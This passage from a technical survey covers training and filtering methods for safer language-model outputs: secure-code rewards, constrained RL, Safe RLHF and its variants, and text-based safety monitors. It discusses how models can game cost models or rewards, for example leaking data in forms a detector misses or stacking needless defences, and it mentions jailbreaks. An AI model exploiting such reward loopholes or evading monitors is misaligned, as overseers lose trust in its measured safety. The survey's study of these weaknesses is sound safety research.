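The first measure suits a developer who deploys whatever works, since it gives the chance that a deployed program is safe. X is better for a developer who can reliably find flaws, because it leaves more good programs once the flawed ones are removed. The table above contains a mild example, in which Fable 5.1 leads Opus 5 in both working programs and working and secure ones, but a slightly larger share of Opus 5's working programs is secure.

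Another problem with the first measure is that it compares agents on different tasks. An agent that solves only easy tasks may look careful just because those tasks have fewer pitfalls. Zhao and colleagues therefore also compared four models on the tasks that all of them had solved. Models that solved more tasks overall did not necessarily write secure code more often. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which solved the fewest tasks overall, wrote secure code for 30.4% of the shared tasks, while Claude 4 Sonnet, which solved the most, did so for 18.3%. Gemini 3 Pro solved about twice as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent but averaged 21.4% on the shared tasks.

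### Training against a flaw detector

Training can also teach a model to write safer code. SecCoderX, a method by Wu and colleagues, reuses large datasets collected by researchers who build vulnerability detectors. These datasets contain flawed code from real projects, labelled by type of weakness, but not the requests that would lead a programmer to write it. Wu and colleagues use Gemini 2.5 Pro to write those requests. For each piece of flawed code, the model suggests several kinds of project where the code might occur, then writes a programming task for each that is likely to lead to the same flaw. For example, a query built by joining strings might come from a login service or a reporting tool. This process produced 24,000 tasks covering 24 weaknesses in five programming languages.

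During training, a second model with 8 billion parameters checks each program for the specific weakness that the task is meant to provoke. On four test collections, 59% of the programs it flagged were vulnerable, compared with 54% for a version that wasn't given a specific weakness to check for.

The reward must also protect function, or the model could learn to write nothing. Tests for 24,000 tasks would be expensive, so Wu and colleagues compare each program with the one that the model wrote for the same task before training:

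$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1+r_{\text{sim}}).$$

*r*_format is 1 for a properly marked block of code, and *r*_vul is 2 if the detector finds no flaw and 0 if it finds one. The length term *r*_len is 1 if the new program is at most 30% shorter or at most 50% longer than the old one, −0.5 if it is between 30% and 50% shorter, and −2 otherwise. *r*_sim measures how similar the two programs are in structure, from 0 to 1. Suppose the model previously wrote the customer lookup with the pasted name. The similarity score for the second answer below is invented.

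| New answer | *r*_vul | *r*_len | *r*_sim | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the same pasted query | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| a query with a placeholder | 2 | 1 | 0.8 | 7.6 |
| a block with no code in it | 2 | −2 | 0 | −3 |

The formula favours small repairs, which can cause problems in short programs. The endpoint that shows a customer's record has four lines, so a two-line access check makes it exactly 50% longer and still earns the full length reward. A three-line check exceeds the limit, and the repaired endpoint would score lower than the flawed original. The reward also never measures whether a program works, and a repair that stays close to a faulty original preserves its errors.

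Wu and colleagues judge the outcome with a combined score,

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,s_i,$$

where *f_i* is the functional score of program *i*, from 0 to 1, and *s_i* is 1 if the program is secure and 0 if not. The table gives averages over two benchmarks for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small open model. SafeCoder trains a model on examples of secure code, and ProSec trains it to prefer repaired code to flawed code.

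| Training | Secure | Functional score | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 47.6% | 57.3% | 32.5% |
| SafeCoder | 43.7% | 40.4% | 20.2% |
| ProSec | 48.3% | 37.2% | 20.5% |
| SecCoderX | 54.0% | 56.3% | 35.8% |

On one of the two benchmarks, the earlier methods reduced security flaws but also functionality. ProSec raised the share of secure programs from 61.5% to 69.3% but lowered the functional score from 54.3% to 25.7%. Across three models, the two earlier methods lowered the combined score by 14% to 54%, so they lost more in function than they gained in security.

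SecCoderX raised the combined score by about 10% in relative terms, or 2.0 to 3.5 percentage points. Almost half of the trained model's programs were still insecure. The similarity term may matter less than its place in the formula suggests. Without it, function fell by 5.6 points, but security rose by 2.0 points and the combined score by half a point.

### Rewarding individual tokens

SecCoderX gives one reward for a whole program, although a safe lookup and an unsafe one differ by only a few characters. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (Quan, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents SRCode, which assigns a reward to each token.

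They start from 3,289 pieces of code covering 14 types of weakness. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, repairs the flawed code over several rounds, and CodeQL and manual spot checks confirm the repairs. From these the researchers make 2,500 tasks. The model first learns from worked examples of finding and repairing flaws, then writes code of its own in reinforcement learning. In that stage, a teacher model marks the tokens that make a program secure and looks for remaining flaws. Token *j* of a program with *L* tokens receives

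$$r_j = r_j^{\text{orig}} + \alpha\,\mathbf 1[\,j \text{ is marked as secure}\,] + \frac{r_{\text{global}}}{L}\,\mathbf 1[\text{the program has a flaw}],$$

where *r*^orig comes from an ordinary reward model, α is a fixed bonus, and *r*_global is a negative number that depends on how many flaws there are and how severe they are.

In the safe lookup, the teacher would probably mark the placeholder and the separately passed name, and only those tokens would earn the bonus. In the unsafe version, a total penalty of −2 spread over 40 tokens would take 0.05 from each, including the harmless `return`. The method therefore locates defences for the model but not flaws. The formula also doesn't limit the number of bonuses, so a model might earn more reward by adding defences that the program doesn't need.

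On C and C++ tasks that test function and security together, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B scored 28.9% without extra training and 32.7% after learning from the worked examples. Ordinary reinforcement learning then lowered the score to 30.8%, whereas reinforcement learning with token rewards raised it to 38.5%. On two tests of security alone, SRCode raised the share of secure programs from 75.9% to 88.7% and from 61.9% to 74.8%. On two benchmarks of general programming ability, the score rose from 65.9% to 69.5% on one and stayed at 64.8% on the other.

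Quan and colleagues' reproduction of SafeCoder supports what Wu and colleagues found. SafeCoder raised one security score from 75.9% to 87.2%, almost as much as SRCode did, but lowered the joint score from 28.9% to 19.2%.

Both groups trained only small models, with at most 7 billion parameters, and their methods depend on another model to detect flaws. A model that already avoids most of the flaws the other model can detect would benefit less from this training.

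### Teaching written rules

PurpCode (Liu et al., 2025) first trains a model to refer to written security rules as it reasons about a request. It then uses reinforcement learning with separate rewards for safety and usefulness, so that the model can't score well by refusing everything. The training requests come from the developers' own attempts to make models misbehave, and they cover both requests for help with attacks and ordinary programming. Liu et al. report that the model kept its programming ability and refused fewer harmless requests.

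Quan and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter PurpCode model. It produced secure programs in 89.2% of cases on one security test, slightly more than SRCode, and in 69.8% on the other. On the joint tests it scored 52.0% for Python, close to SRCode's 54.2%, but only 25.0% for C and C++. The comparison lacks a score for the same model before training, so it does not isolate the effect of the rules.

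A company can read written rules and add its own, such as a rule that every endpoint must check whether the caller is allowed to see the record. This is a practical advantage over a learned detector.

### Reminders in the prompt

Adding a security reminder takes almost no effort. The table compares several reminders, using BaxBench leaderboard figures for Claude Opus 4.5, cited by Farinha, and SusVibes results for Claude 4 Sonnet from Zhao and colleagues.

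| Benchmark | Instruction about security | Working | Working and secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaxBench | none | 86.2% | 56.1% |
| BaxBench | follow best practices | 84.7% | 66.1% |
| BaxBench | avoid the weaknesses that the tests check | 80.9% | 68.6% |
| SusVibes | general reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| SusVibes | first choose the likely weaknesses from a list | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| SusVibes | avoid the weakness that the test checks | 55.4% | 15.1% |

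A one-sentence general security reminder improved results on BaxBench almost as much as a list of the tested weaknesses, but on SusVibes even naming the right type of weakness helped little. An agent told that a Django function could leak information through timing must still find where, in a project of several hundred thousand lines.

When Claude 4 Sonnet chose the likely weaknesses itself, it selected about seven per task and still often missed the right one. More of its insecure solutions became secure, but some that had been working and secure stopped working. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent focused on security and neglected other requirements.

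The security of the code depends heavily on which risks the model is warned about. *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation* (2026) describes a system that identifies the risks of each task and warns the model about them before it writes code. In one Python test, 90.8% of programs were safe with these warnings, compared with 40.1% with warnings about random weaknesses. On BaxBench, the system improved security but modestly reduced the number of working programs.

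### When secure code fails the tests

Farinha tried something closer to company practice by giving agents a list of security requirements suited to the task. The list came from a manual that Farinha wrote, not from the benchmarks' tests. On 28 BaxBench scenarios, the share of Claude Opus 4.5's working programs that withstood the attacks rose from 17 of 26 (65%) to 18 of 21 (86%). But fewer programs worked, so the number that both worked and withstood the attacks rose by only one. With one attempt per scenario, that difference is too small to be meaningful.

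Six programs failed functional tests that they had passed without the requirements. Two contained real mistakes, such as a check that rejected every valid input. The other four were stricter than the tests allowed. For instance, one required passwords of at least eight characters, while the test used `pass1`, and another would not start when given the benchmark's 11-character secret.

In separate runs with Claude Opus 4.7, Farinha retested the finished programs using values that followed published security standards. With one framework, 20 programs then both worked and were secure with the requirements, compared with 17 without them. With another framework, the count was 19 in both cases. The samples are small, and Farinha chose the new values after seeing the first results, but the retests suggest that some of the apparent trade-off between function and security comes from tests that treat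 insecure behaviour as correct.

The scoring can also miss benefits. Of the 28 programs that Opus 4.5 wrote with the requirements, 16 limited how many requests or resources a visitor could use, while none of the programs it wrote without them did, but no test in the benchmark rewarded this. The requirements also had a gap, since they did not mention that some text patterns take extremely long to match. In a scenario that tested for this weakness, the program failed with and without the requirements but passed when the prompt named it.

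### Feedback from analysers and reviewers

Agents can also check and repair a program after writing it. In AutoSafeCoder (Nunez et al., 2024), one agent writes the code, a second looks for flaws in it, and a third runs it on altered inputs. The first agent then revises the code based on what the other two find. Nunez et al. report 13% fewer vulnerabilities than in code written by a single model, with no loss of functionality.

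The gain depends on which flaws the checker can detect and how often it is wrong. Wu and colleagues found that language models reviewing code miss some flaws and often flag harmless programs. A false warning can lead the writing agent to change a sound program, which might break it. Running the functional tests again after each repair would catch much of this damage. An analyser such as CodeQL gives more consistent results, but Wu and colleagues consider it too slow to check the thousands of programs in each step of reinforcement learning. Its slowness matters much less for a developer who checks one program before deploying it.

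### Code that contacts a scammer

The tests described so far look for mistakes that an outsider could exploit. A program without such mistakes can still send its user's data to a criminal. Scam2Prompt, a test from 2025, takes known scam websites and turns what they pretend to offer into harmless-sounding programming requests. Of the programs that language models wrote in response, 4.24% contained malicious web addresses, presumably learned from web pages in the models' training data. The rate is probably lower for ordinary requests, which aren't modelled on scams.

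Suppose the developer of the customer lookup asks the agent to add a service that verifies postal addresses, and the agent remembers the web address of a fake service run by a scammer. The new code could use placeholders in every query and check every caller's permissions, but still send each customer's details to the scammer. A detector that looks for weaknesses named in the Common Weakness Enumeration would miss this, because the list catalogues errors in how software works and this code works as written. Allowing the program to contact only approved web addresses would stop the leak, as long as the person who approves them checks who runs each service.

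## What carries over from constrained reinforcement learning?

SecCoderX's reward gives a program 2 points when the detector finds no flaw, and META-SEA's subtracts half a point when a scam succeeds. The developers chose these numbers by hand. In constrained reinforcement learning, the developer instead sets a limit, such as leaks in at most 1% of conversations, and the training procedure adjusts the penalty until the model meets the limit. The approach comes from control and robotics, and several groups have since applied it to language models.

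### A penalty that adjusts itself

The constrained Markov decision process of the first section asks for the highest expected reward *J_R* among policies whose expected cost *J_C* is at most *d*. The Lagrangian method combines the two in one quantity, using a multiplier λ that is never negative:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\lambda\ge 0}\ \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda),\qquad \mathcal L(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big).$$

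Suppose one player picks the policy and an opponent then picks λ to make the result as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the bracket is positive, and the opponent can lower the result without bound by raising λ. If the policy keeps to the limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes the result *J_R*. The first player therefore does best by picking the highest-reward policy that keeps to the limit, which solves the original problem.

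In practice, training alternates between the two players. With λ fixed, the agent simply has a new reward, *r* − λ*c*, and any standard algorithm can improve the policy. The software then measures the cost and updates the multiplier by a rule that OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives as

$$\lambda_{k+1}=\max\big(\lambda_k+\eta\,(J_C(\pi)-d),\ 0\big),$$

where η is a step size. Suppose the tax assistant earns 10 points for each request it settles, the limit is 1%, λ starts at 0 and η is 1,000. The leak rates below are invented.

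| Update | Measured leak rate | Change in λ | New λ | Highest leak risk worth taking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | +50 | 50 | 20% |
| 2 | 3% | +20 | 70 | 14% |
| 3 | 0.4% | −6 | 64 | 16% |

A request with leak risk *p* earns 10 − λ*p* points on average, so it is worth settling only if *p* is below 10/λ. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation. A request with a 1% risk is worth nothing at the fixed penalty of 1,000 considered in the first section, but it is worth 9.36 points when λ is 64.

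The best policy under a limit may have to make some decisions at random. Suppose answering any one of 100 doubtful requests carries a 2% risk of a leak, and the limit is an average of one leak across all 100. Answering every request would cause two leaks on average, so the best policy answers each with a probability of one half. Two clients who make the same request may then get different responses.

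### Compared with hand-picked penalties

Roy and colleagues measured how hard it is to find good penalties by hand. They trained a video-game character to reach a goal while following three rules: look at a marker 90% of the time, stay off lava 99% of the time, and have energy left 99% of the time. For each rule they tried seven penalties, from a tenth of the main reward's scale to ten times it. With the first rule alone, every penalty enforced the rule and many still allowed good performance. With the first two rules, only 2 of the 49 combinations gave a character that obeyed both and did the task well, and with all three rules, none of the 343 combinations did.

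The Lagrangian method worked for each of five rules when Roy and colleagues imposed them one at a time. Under all five at once, the character obeyed every rule but failed the task entirely, much as an assistant could stop leaks by refusing everyone. They solved this by also requiring the character to reach its goal in 99% of episodes. An assistant could similarly be required to resolve, say, 95% of genuine requests. The five-rule runs lasted 10 million steps, while each run in the search over fixed penalties lasted only 3 million, so the comparison is not quite even.

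A limit that no policy can meet causes a different failure. When the researchers forbade the character ever to touch the ground, the multiplier kept rising and performance collapsed. They prevented this by rescaling the multipliers so that they and the weight on the main reward always add up to 1. For a language model, a faulty leak detector could create such a limit. If the detector flags 2% of replies whatever the assistant writes, the assistant cannot meet a limit of 1% on the measured rate.

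The multiplier can also overshoot, because it accumulates past violations and stays high after they stop. In the example above, λ would need about eleven updates at a leak rate of 0.4% to fall from 64 to 0, and the assistant would be too cautious in the meantime. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reduces this overshoot by making the multiplier also respond to how far violations currently exceed the limit and how fast that excess is changing.

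Developers still have to choose the multiplier's starting value and step size. According to OmniSafe, large values can lead to low reward and small ones to violations. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) stresses how much the results depend on the multiplier. In vehicle control, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026) reports that a fast-growing multiplier destabilised training, although it promotes a rival method and used a single random seed.

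### Safety Gym

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of 18 constrained environments in which a simulated robot must reach goals, press buttons or push a box without touching hazards. The researchers counted the steps with an unsafe contact and set a limit of 25 per episode of 1,000 steps.

They added a multiplier to two standard training algorithms, PPO and TRPO, and compared the results with constrained policy optimisation (CPO). CPO calculates a penalty from scratch at each update instead of keeping a running multiplier. It bases the penalty on an approximation of how a small change in the policy will affect the cost. The scores below are averages relative to PPO without a constraint.

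| Method | Reward | Cost above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO with a multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The Lagrangian methods removed nearly all of the excess cost but kept only a quarter to a third of the reward. CPO kept most of the reward, but its cost stayed well above the limit, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors. On a four-legged robot, the Lagrangian methods got almost no reward, although unconstrained PPO learned to walk. *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark, also found that Lagrangian methods were the safest overall but learned the task poorly on robot arms. On industrial planning problems, *SafeOR-Gym* (2025) found that TRPO with a multiplier often struck a good balance between reward and cost, but that no method was best on every problem.

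The robots also had many unsafe contacts during training, because these algorithms learn about unsafe events only when they occur. An assistant would therefore have to train on simulated clients with invented secrets.

### Safe RLHF

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Each preference has to cover both helpfulness and harm, even when the two conflict. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, a detailed plan is more helpful than a refusal but also more harmful.

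*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2024) separated helpfulness from harm. Annotators marked each answer as harmful or harmless, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harm. Their agreement was 69% on helpfulness and 67% on harm, compared with 62% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness rankings trained a reward model. The harm rankings and labels trained a cost model, whose score *C* should be positive for harmful answers and negative for harmless ones. For a pair in which answer *a* is more harmful than answer *b*, training minimises

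$$-\log\sigma(C_a-C_b)-\log\sigma(s_aC_a)-\log\sigma(s_bC_b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where *s* is +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The first term ranks *a* above *b*, and the other two put each answer on the correct side of zero.

Dai and colleagues wanted every answer to get a score of at most zero from the cost model, but they considered this difficult to guarantee with reinforcement learning. They instead limited the average score and enforced the limit with a multiplier. They started from Alpaca-7B, a small model from 2023, and ran three rounds of collecting judgements, retraining the reward and cost models, and training the chatbot. From the second round, researchers also attacked the chatbot and added successful attacks to the prompts.

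Annotators found 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers harmful, but only 2.45% of the final model's. The final model was also more helpful. Its gains in Elo, the rating system used in chess, imply that people would prefer its answers to Alpaca's about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness. Of the seven fixed weights tested, from 0.01 to 100, the extreme ones sacrificed one aim for the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, improved the model less than the multiplier did.

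### Ten impostors in a thousand

The tax assistant can meet a limit on its average leak rate and still leak its client's information to every impostor. Suppose 10 of 1,000 prompts come from impostors and the assistant leaks on all ten. Its leak rate is 1%, which meets a 1% limit, so the multiplier stops rising and training shifts to helpfulness. If impostors later send 100 of every 1,000 prompts, the same assistant will leak in 10% of its conversations.

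A developer could set a separate limit for impostors, such as leaks on at most 1% of their prompts, and the assistant would far exceed it. But the same problem can recur within that group, since a model might meet the limit by resisting common scams and still leak every time an impostor uses a rare one.

A limit on the average score has another loophole when scores can be negative, because a safe answer can offset an unsafe one. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this safety compensation in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one answer scores −10 and another 5. The average is −2.5, which meets a limit of zero even though the second answer is unsafe. They also took a model whose average was below the limit while nearly half its answers were unsafe, and found that more training under the average limit did not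 make it safer. In control tasks, *SHAPO* (2026) reports that standard methods lowered the average cost but left some episodes with very high costs.

#### Penalising each violation

RePO, the method Peng and colleagues propose, replaces each score *C* with max(*C*, 0) before averaging, so a very harmless answer can no longer offset a harmful one. The two answers in their example then score 0 and 5, and the average of 2.5 exceeds the limit. During training, safe answers are scored only on helpfulness, while unsafe ones also incur a penalty. The penalty's weight grows with every violation, up to a cap, and never falls.

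The comparison of RePO with Safe RLHF used two small models. The cost model and GPT-4 judged answers to different sets of prompts, so the last two columns are not directly comparable.

| Model | Training | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | none | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | 96.1% | 72.0% |
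| Llama 3.2 3B | ordinary fine-tuning | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | 91.5% | 68.6% |

RePO slightly raised both models' helpfulness, as scored by the reward model, while Safe RLHF slightly lowered it. RePO aims for zero violations, but 4% to 9% of the answers from RePO-trained models were still unsafe, even by the cost model's scores.

### What "certifiable" covers

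Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, replace the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty on whatever exceeds the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\max\big(J_C(\pi)-d,\ 0\big).$$

RePO removes negative scores before averaging, but this formula averages first. The assistant that leaks to all ten impostors would therefore still receive no penalty under a 1% limit. Pandit and colleagues acknowledge that their constraint holds on average and not for each sample.

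Their theorem says that if rewards are at most *R*_max in size and λ ≥ *R*_max/ε, the policy that maximises this formula exceeds the limit by at most ε and gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. A policy that exceeded the limit by more than ε would receive a penalty greater than λε, which is at least *R*_max and so cancels any reward it could get. A policy within the limit receives no penalty. For example, with rewards between 0 and 10, a limit of 1% and an ε of one percentage point, λ must be at least 1,000, and the theorem guarantees an average leak rate of at most 2%.

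The proof has a small gap because it assumes that the best policy within the limit has an average reward of at least zero. The theorem also allows negative rewards, in which case λ must be twice as large.

"Certifiable" therefore applies only to the cost model's average score over the training prompt distribution, for a policy that solves the optimisation problem exactly. It does not cover individual answers, a different mix of prompts, or harm that the cost model misses. It also doesn't cover the models the researchers trained, because they chose λ by experiment rather than from the theorem, and training finds only an approximate solution. A related result does apply to individual answers when software generates several drafts and picks the one with the best penalised score. If at least one draft is within the limit and λ is large enough, the chosen draft exceeds the limit by at most ε,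 according to the cost model.

The experimental results depended heavily on λ. When λ was 30, every plotted answer was in the safe region, even for jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request to get past a model's safeguards. But many answers became much less helpful. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many jailbreaks still succeeded. With a fixed penalty, the developer therefore has to choose λ, a choice the adaptive multiplier was supposed to make unnecessary.

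On 120 new jailbreak prompts, the researchers' own cost model rated 106 of the new model's answers as safe and 22 of Safe RLHF's. The difference was smaller when people compared answers on a mixture of prompts. They judged the new model's answer less harmful in 677 of 1,172 comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 455.

### The cost model is what gets satisfied

All of these methods limit a cost model's score, so they do not penalise leaks that the cost model misses. If the cost model detects account numbers written in digits but not in words, training can bring the measured leak rate to zero while the assistant still leaks the numbers in words. A larger multiplier would not help, because the cost assigned to those leaks is zero.

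Cost models do make such mistakes. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified about 86% of answers correctly on data like its training data, but it may do much worse on other data. Pandit and colleagues had experts check the Safe RLHF model's answers to 1,000 prompts. The experts confirmed at least 714 as safe, but the Safe RLHF cost model accepted only 94. Its judgments seemed to depend on wording rather than meaning, and it flagged an answer that called social engineering unethical and told the user not to attempt it. A similar model might penalise the assistant for writing "I can't share the account number" and accept a paraphrase of the tax notice.

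RePO's results need the same caution. The cost model used to train RePO classified 96.1% of RePO's answers as safe, whereas GPT-4 classified 72.0% as safe. The two evaluations used different prompts, which may explain part of the gap.

Pandit and colleagues also argue that the cost model's training formula is flawed because rankings can outweigh labels. In their example, a harmless answer always ranks as more harmful than another harmless answer, which scores −0.9. With ten ranking terms and five label terms, they find that the first answer scores about 0.1, which wrongly marks it as harmful. But in the formula as Dai and colleagues write it, every pair adds its own label terms. With ten of each, the same calculation gives −0.45, which correctly marks the answer as harmless. The keyword errors are better evidence against the cost model than this argument.

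Ray and colleagues address the objection that constraints only move the specification problem from the reward to the cost. They reply that developers can learn costs from human judgements, just as they learn rewards, and that a learned prohibition may transfer better between tasks. For example, a robot should not strike a human whatever it is building. The assistant's rule about sharing a tax return transfers less well, because it depends on who receives the return and why.

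### Learning the cost from a written rule

Some researchers have tried to derive the cost from the wording of a rule. In HazardWorld, the lava-grid benchmark built by Yang, Hu and colleagues, the agent receives each rule in ordinary English. A rule may limit visits to a type of square, require the agent to keep its distance from one, or depend on the order of events. In their method, POLCO, an interpreter predicts from the rule which squares it forbids and how many violations it allows. A second network uses these predictions to choose moves. POLCO earned more reward and broke fewer rules than earlier methods, but the benchmark remained difficult.

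Dong et al. (2024) built a trajectory-level translator, TTCT, that needs no hand-written cost function. It learns from trajectories paired with written descriptions, estimates whether a whole trajectory matches the behaviour a rule forbids, and distributes the cost among the steps. Chua et al. (2025) instead inferred constraints from examples of good and bad behaviour and tested this on text-based navigation with changing danger zones.

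All these worlds are much simpler than a mailbox. A program can look up which squares are lava, and an agent moving at random will soon step on one. Lava also doesn't adapt to the agent, whereas someone who is refused private information can try again with a different story. To learn "only my accountant may see my tax papers" in the same way, a model would need many conversations labelled with the true identity of the person asking, and would still have to apply the rule without those labels. For code, the harm appears only when someone runs the program with hostile input. The rule against SQL injection already has an exact form, so learning it from a sentence could only add errors.

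### Better suited to the lookup than to the mailbox

Constrained training fits the customer lookup better than the tax assistant, mainly because the cost doesn't have to come from a learned model. Test software can try the injection attack on each program the agent writes and assign a cost of 1 if it succeeds. The test is easy to repeat, and a flawed program in an isolated test environment harms nobody. A second limit could require 95% of programs to pass their functional tests, so that the agent can't avoid flaws by writing nothing. Multipliers for the two limits would replace hand-set weights like those in SecCoderX.

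An average limit is also more acceptable for code, because an analyser or a reviewer can still reject a flawed program before the public uses it. The missing access check remains a problem, since no test can penalise a program for breaking a rule that nobody has stated.

A simulator can set an exact cost for some of the assistant's leaks too, because it assigns the impostor's role and can search each reply for the invented account number. Detecting paraphrased leaks still requires a learned judge, and real impostors may behave differently from simulated ones. They can also keep trying, so even a leak rate of 1% per attempt would not stop a persistent impostor for long.

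## Can a safety filter work on text?

Training cannot rule out every leak, so developers can add a safety filter that checks each action before the agent carries it out and replaces any that would lead to a violation. Engineers have long used such filters on robots and vehicles, and several groups have now built versions for language models.

### Monitor, fallback and switch

A safety filter consists of a monitor, a fallback policy and a switching rule. The monitor estimates whether a safe outcome would still be possible after the agent's proposed action. If so, the switching rule lets the action through. If not, it runs the fallback policy's action instead, which is the safest one available.

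The monitor and the fallback can both come from the safety value function. Let ℓ(*s*) be the failure margin, the signed distance from state *s* to failure. The value of a state is the best achievable worst margin over time:

$$V(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{t\ge 0}\ \ell(s_t),\qquad s_0=s.$$

*V*(*s*) is the largest value, across all policies, of the smallest margin that ever occurs when the agent starts from state *s*. If *V*(*s*) is negative, the agent will fail whatever it does, even if its current margin is large.

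In the driving test by Pandya and colleagues, the car travels at 10 metres per second and its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres. If such a car is heading straight for a long wall and immediately makes its tightest turn, it gets 12 metres closer to the wall before it starts to move away.

| Distance to the wall (margin) | Value | Can the car still avoid the wall? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 8 m | yes |
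| 15 m | 3 m | yes, if it turns now |
| 10 m | −2 m | no |

The agent chooses a direction every half second, during which the car travels 5 metres. At 20 metres from the wall, the monitor allows the car to go straight because the value at 15 metres is still positive. At 15 metres, the monitor rejects the same choice, and the fallback turns the car. A monitor that checked only for a collision in the next half second would allow the car to go straight until it was 5 metres from the wall, when turning could no longer prevent a collision.

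### ReGuard

Pandya and colleagues trained a filter, ReGuard, to learn this value function from text. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning in simulators that report the failure margin after each action. The same model serves as monitor and fallback. In the driving task, for example, it gives each of the three possible answers (left, straight or right) a safety value, and the fallback picks the answer with the highest value.

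#### Driving from a description

The car had to reach the end of a track without hitting two obstacles or leaving the road. ReGuard received only a written description of the car's position and the distances around it. In the first test, each system did all the steering itself.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that knows the true positions | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
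| Model trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.8% | 76.8% |

The last three models were not trained for the task, and all are now old, so the comparison with the model trained on verdicts is more informative. That model's success rate rose to 81.9% when its verdicts came from the filter that knows the true positions. It failed when the verdicts came from a language model, which could not tell which actions would lead to trouble later.

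ReGuard's monitor was much weaker than its steering. It accepted 99% of the actions from which the fallback could recover, but it also accepted 44% of the unrecoverable ones, because it overestimated the fallback's ability.

In a second test, ReGuard monitored three Llama models and intervened only when it predicted failure. The main baseline was a monitor that stopped the simulation if it predicted that the next action would cause a crash. This baseline had the lowest failure rate, but models using it reached the goal no more often than unprotected models, and stopping the simulation is not an option for a real car. Adding a good fallback policy hardly helped, because the baseline predicted crashes too late. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models, although it had not been trained with the larger two.

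#### A $50 shopping cart

In the second task, an agent saw the text of a web shop's cart page and could remove up to five items before checkout. The margin was $50 minus the cart's total. A cart that starts above $50 has a negative margin, so the researchers judged success by the total at checkout.

The test used only eight starting carts. ReGuard succeeded with seven (87.5%), and the model it started from succeeded with five (62.5%). GPT-4o also succeeded with seven, without any training for the task. The result shows that a filter can learn to plan removals from a web page, but not that it does so better than a general model.

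#### Advice to a driver

In the third task, another language model played a human driver, and ReGuard could only give the driver advice in ordinary sentences. One version of the driver had no special instructions, while the other did the opposite of the advice unless it sounded urgent.

| Driver | Success without ReGuard | Success with ReGuard | Steps with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| no special instructions | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
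| listens only to urgent advice | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

ReGuard learned to stress danger and use capital letters with the second driver. However, ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering choice, which the researchers had computed from the car's true position. The task therefore tested whether ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what the driver should do.

#### What the tasks supplied

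All three tasks had a margin measured in metres or dollars and a simulator in which failure was harmless. Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and they acknowledge that many tasks for agents lack a reliable simulator. Training for each task took 66 to 150 hours on one graphics processor, and each filter enforces only the constraint it was trained on.

The tax assistant also cannot observe who is writing to it. Pandya and colleagues note that when an agent's information fits several true states, a safe policy has to avoid failure in all of them. A message that could come from either the accountant or an impostor therefore has to be treated as cautiously as one from an impostor. However accurately the filter had learned the value function, it would have to block the tax return until the client confirmed the recipient.

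### Control barrier functions

The value function requires a search over everything an agent might do later. A control barrier function replaces that search with a condition on the present. It is a function *b* that is zero or positive in the safe region and negative outside it. The condition limits how fast *b* may fall:

$$\dot b \ \ge\ -\alpha\, b,\qquad \alpha>0,$$

where the dot means rate of change. For *b* to qualify as a barrier function, some available command must satisfy the condition in every state.

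Take the air-hockey arm's mallet, which must stay at least 1 cm above the table. Let *x* be its height in centimetres and *u* its vertical speed, which the filter controls directly. With *b*(*x*) = *x* − 1 and α = 2 per second, the condition becomes

$$u\ \ge\ -2\,(x-1).$$

| Height | Fastest permitted descent |
|---|---|
| 4 cm | 6 cm per second |
| 2 cm | 2 cm per second |
| 1 cm | none |
| 0.5 cm | must rise by at least 1 cm per second |

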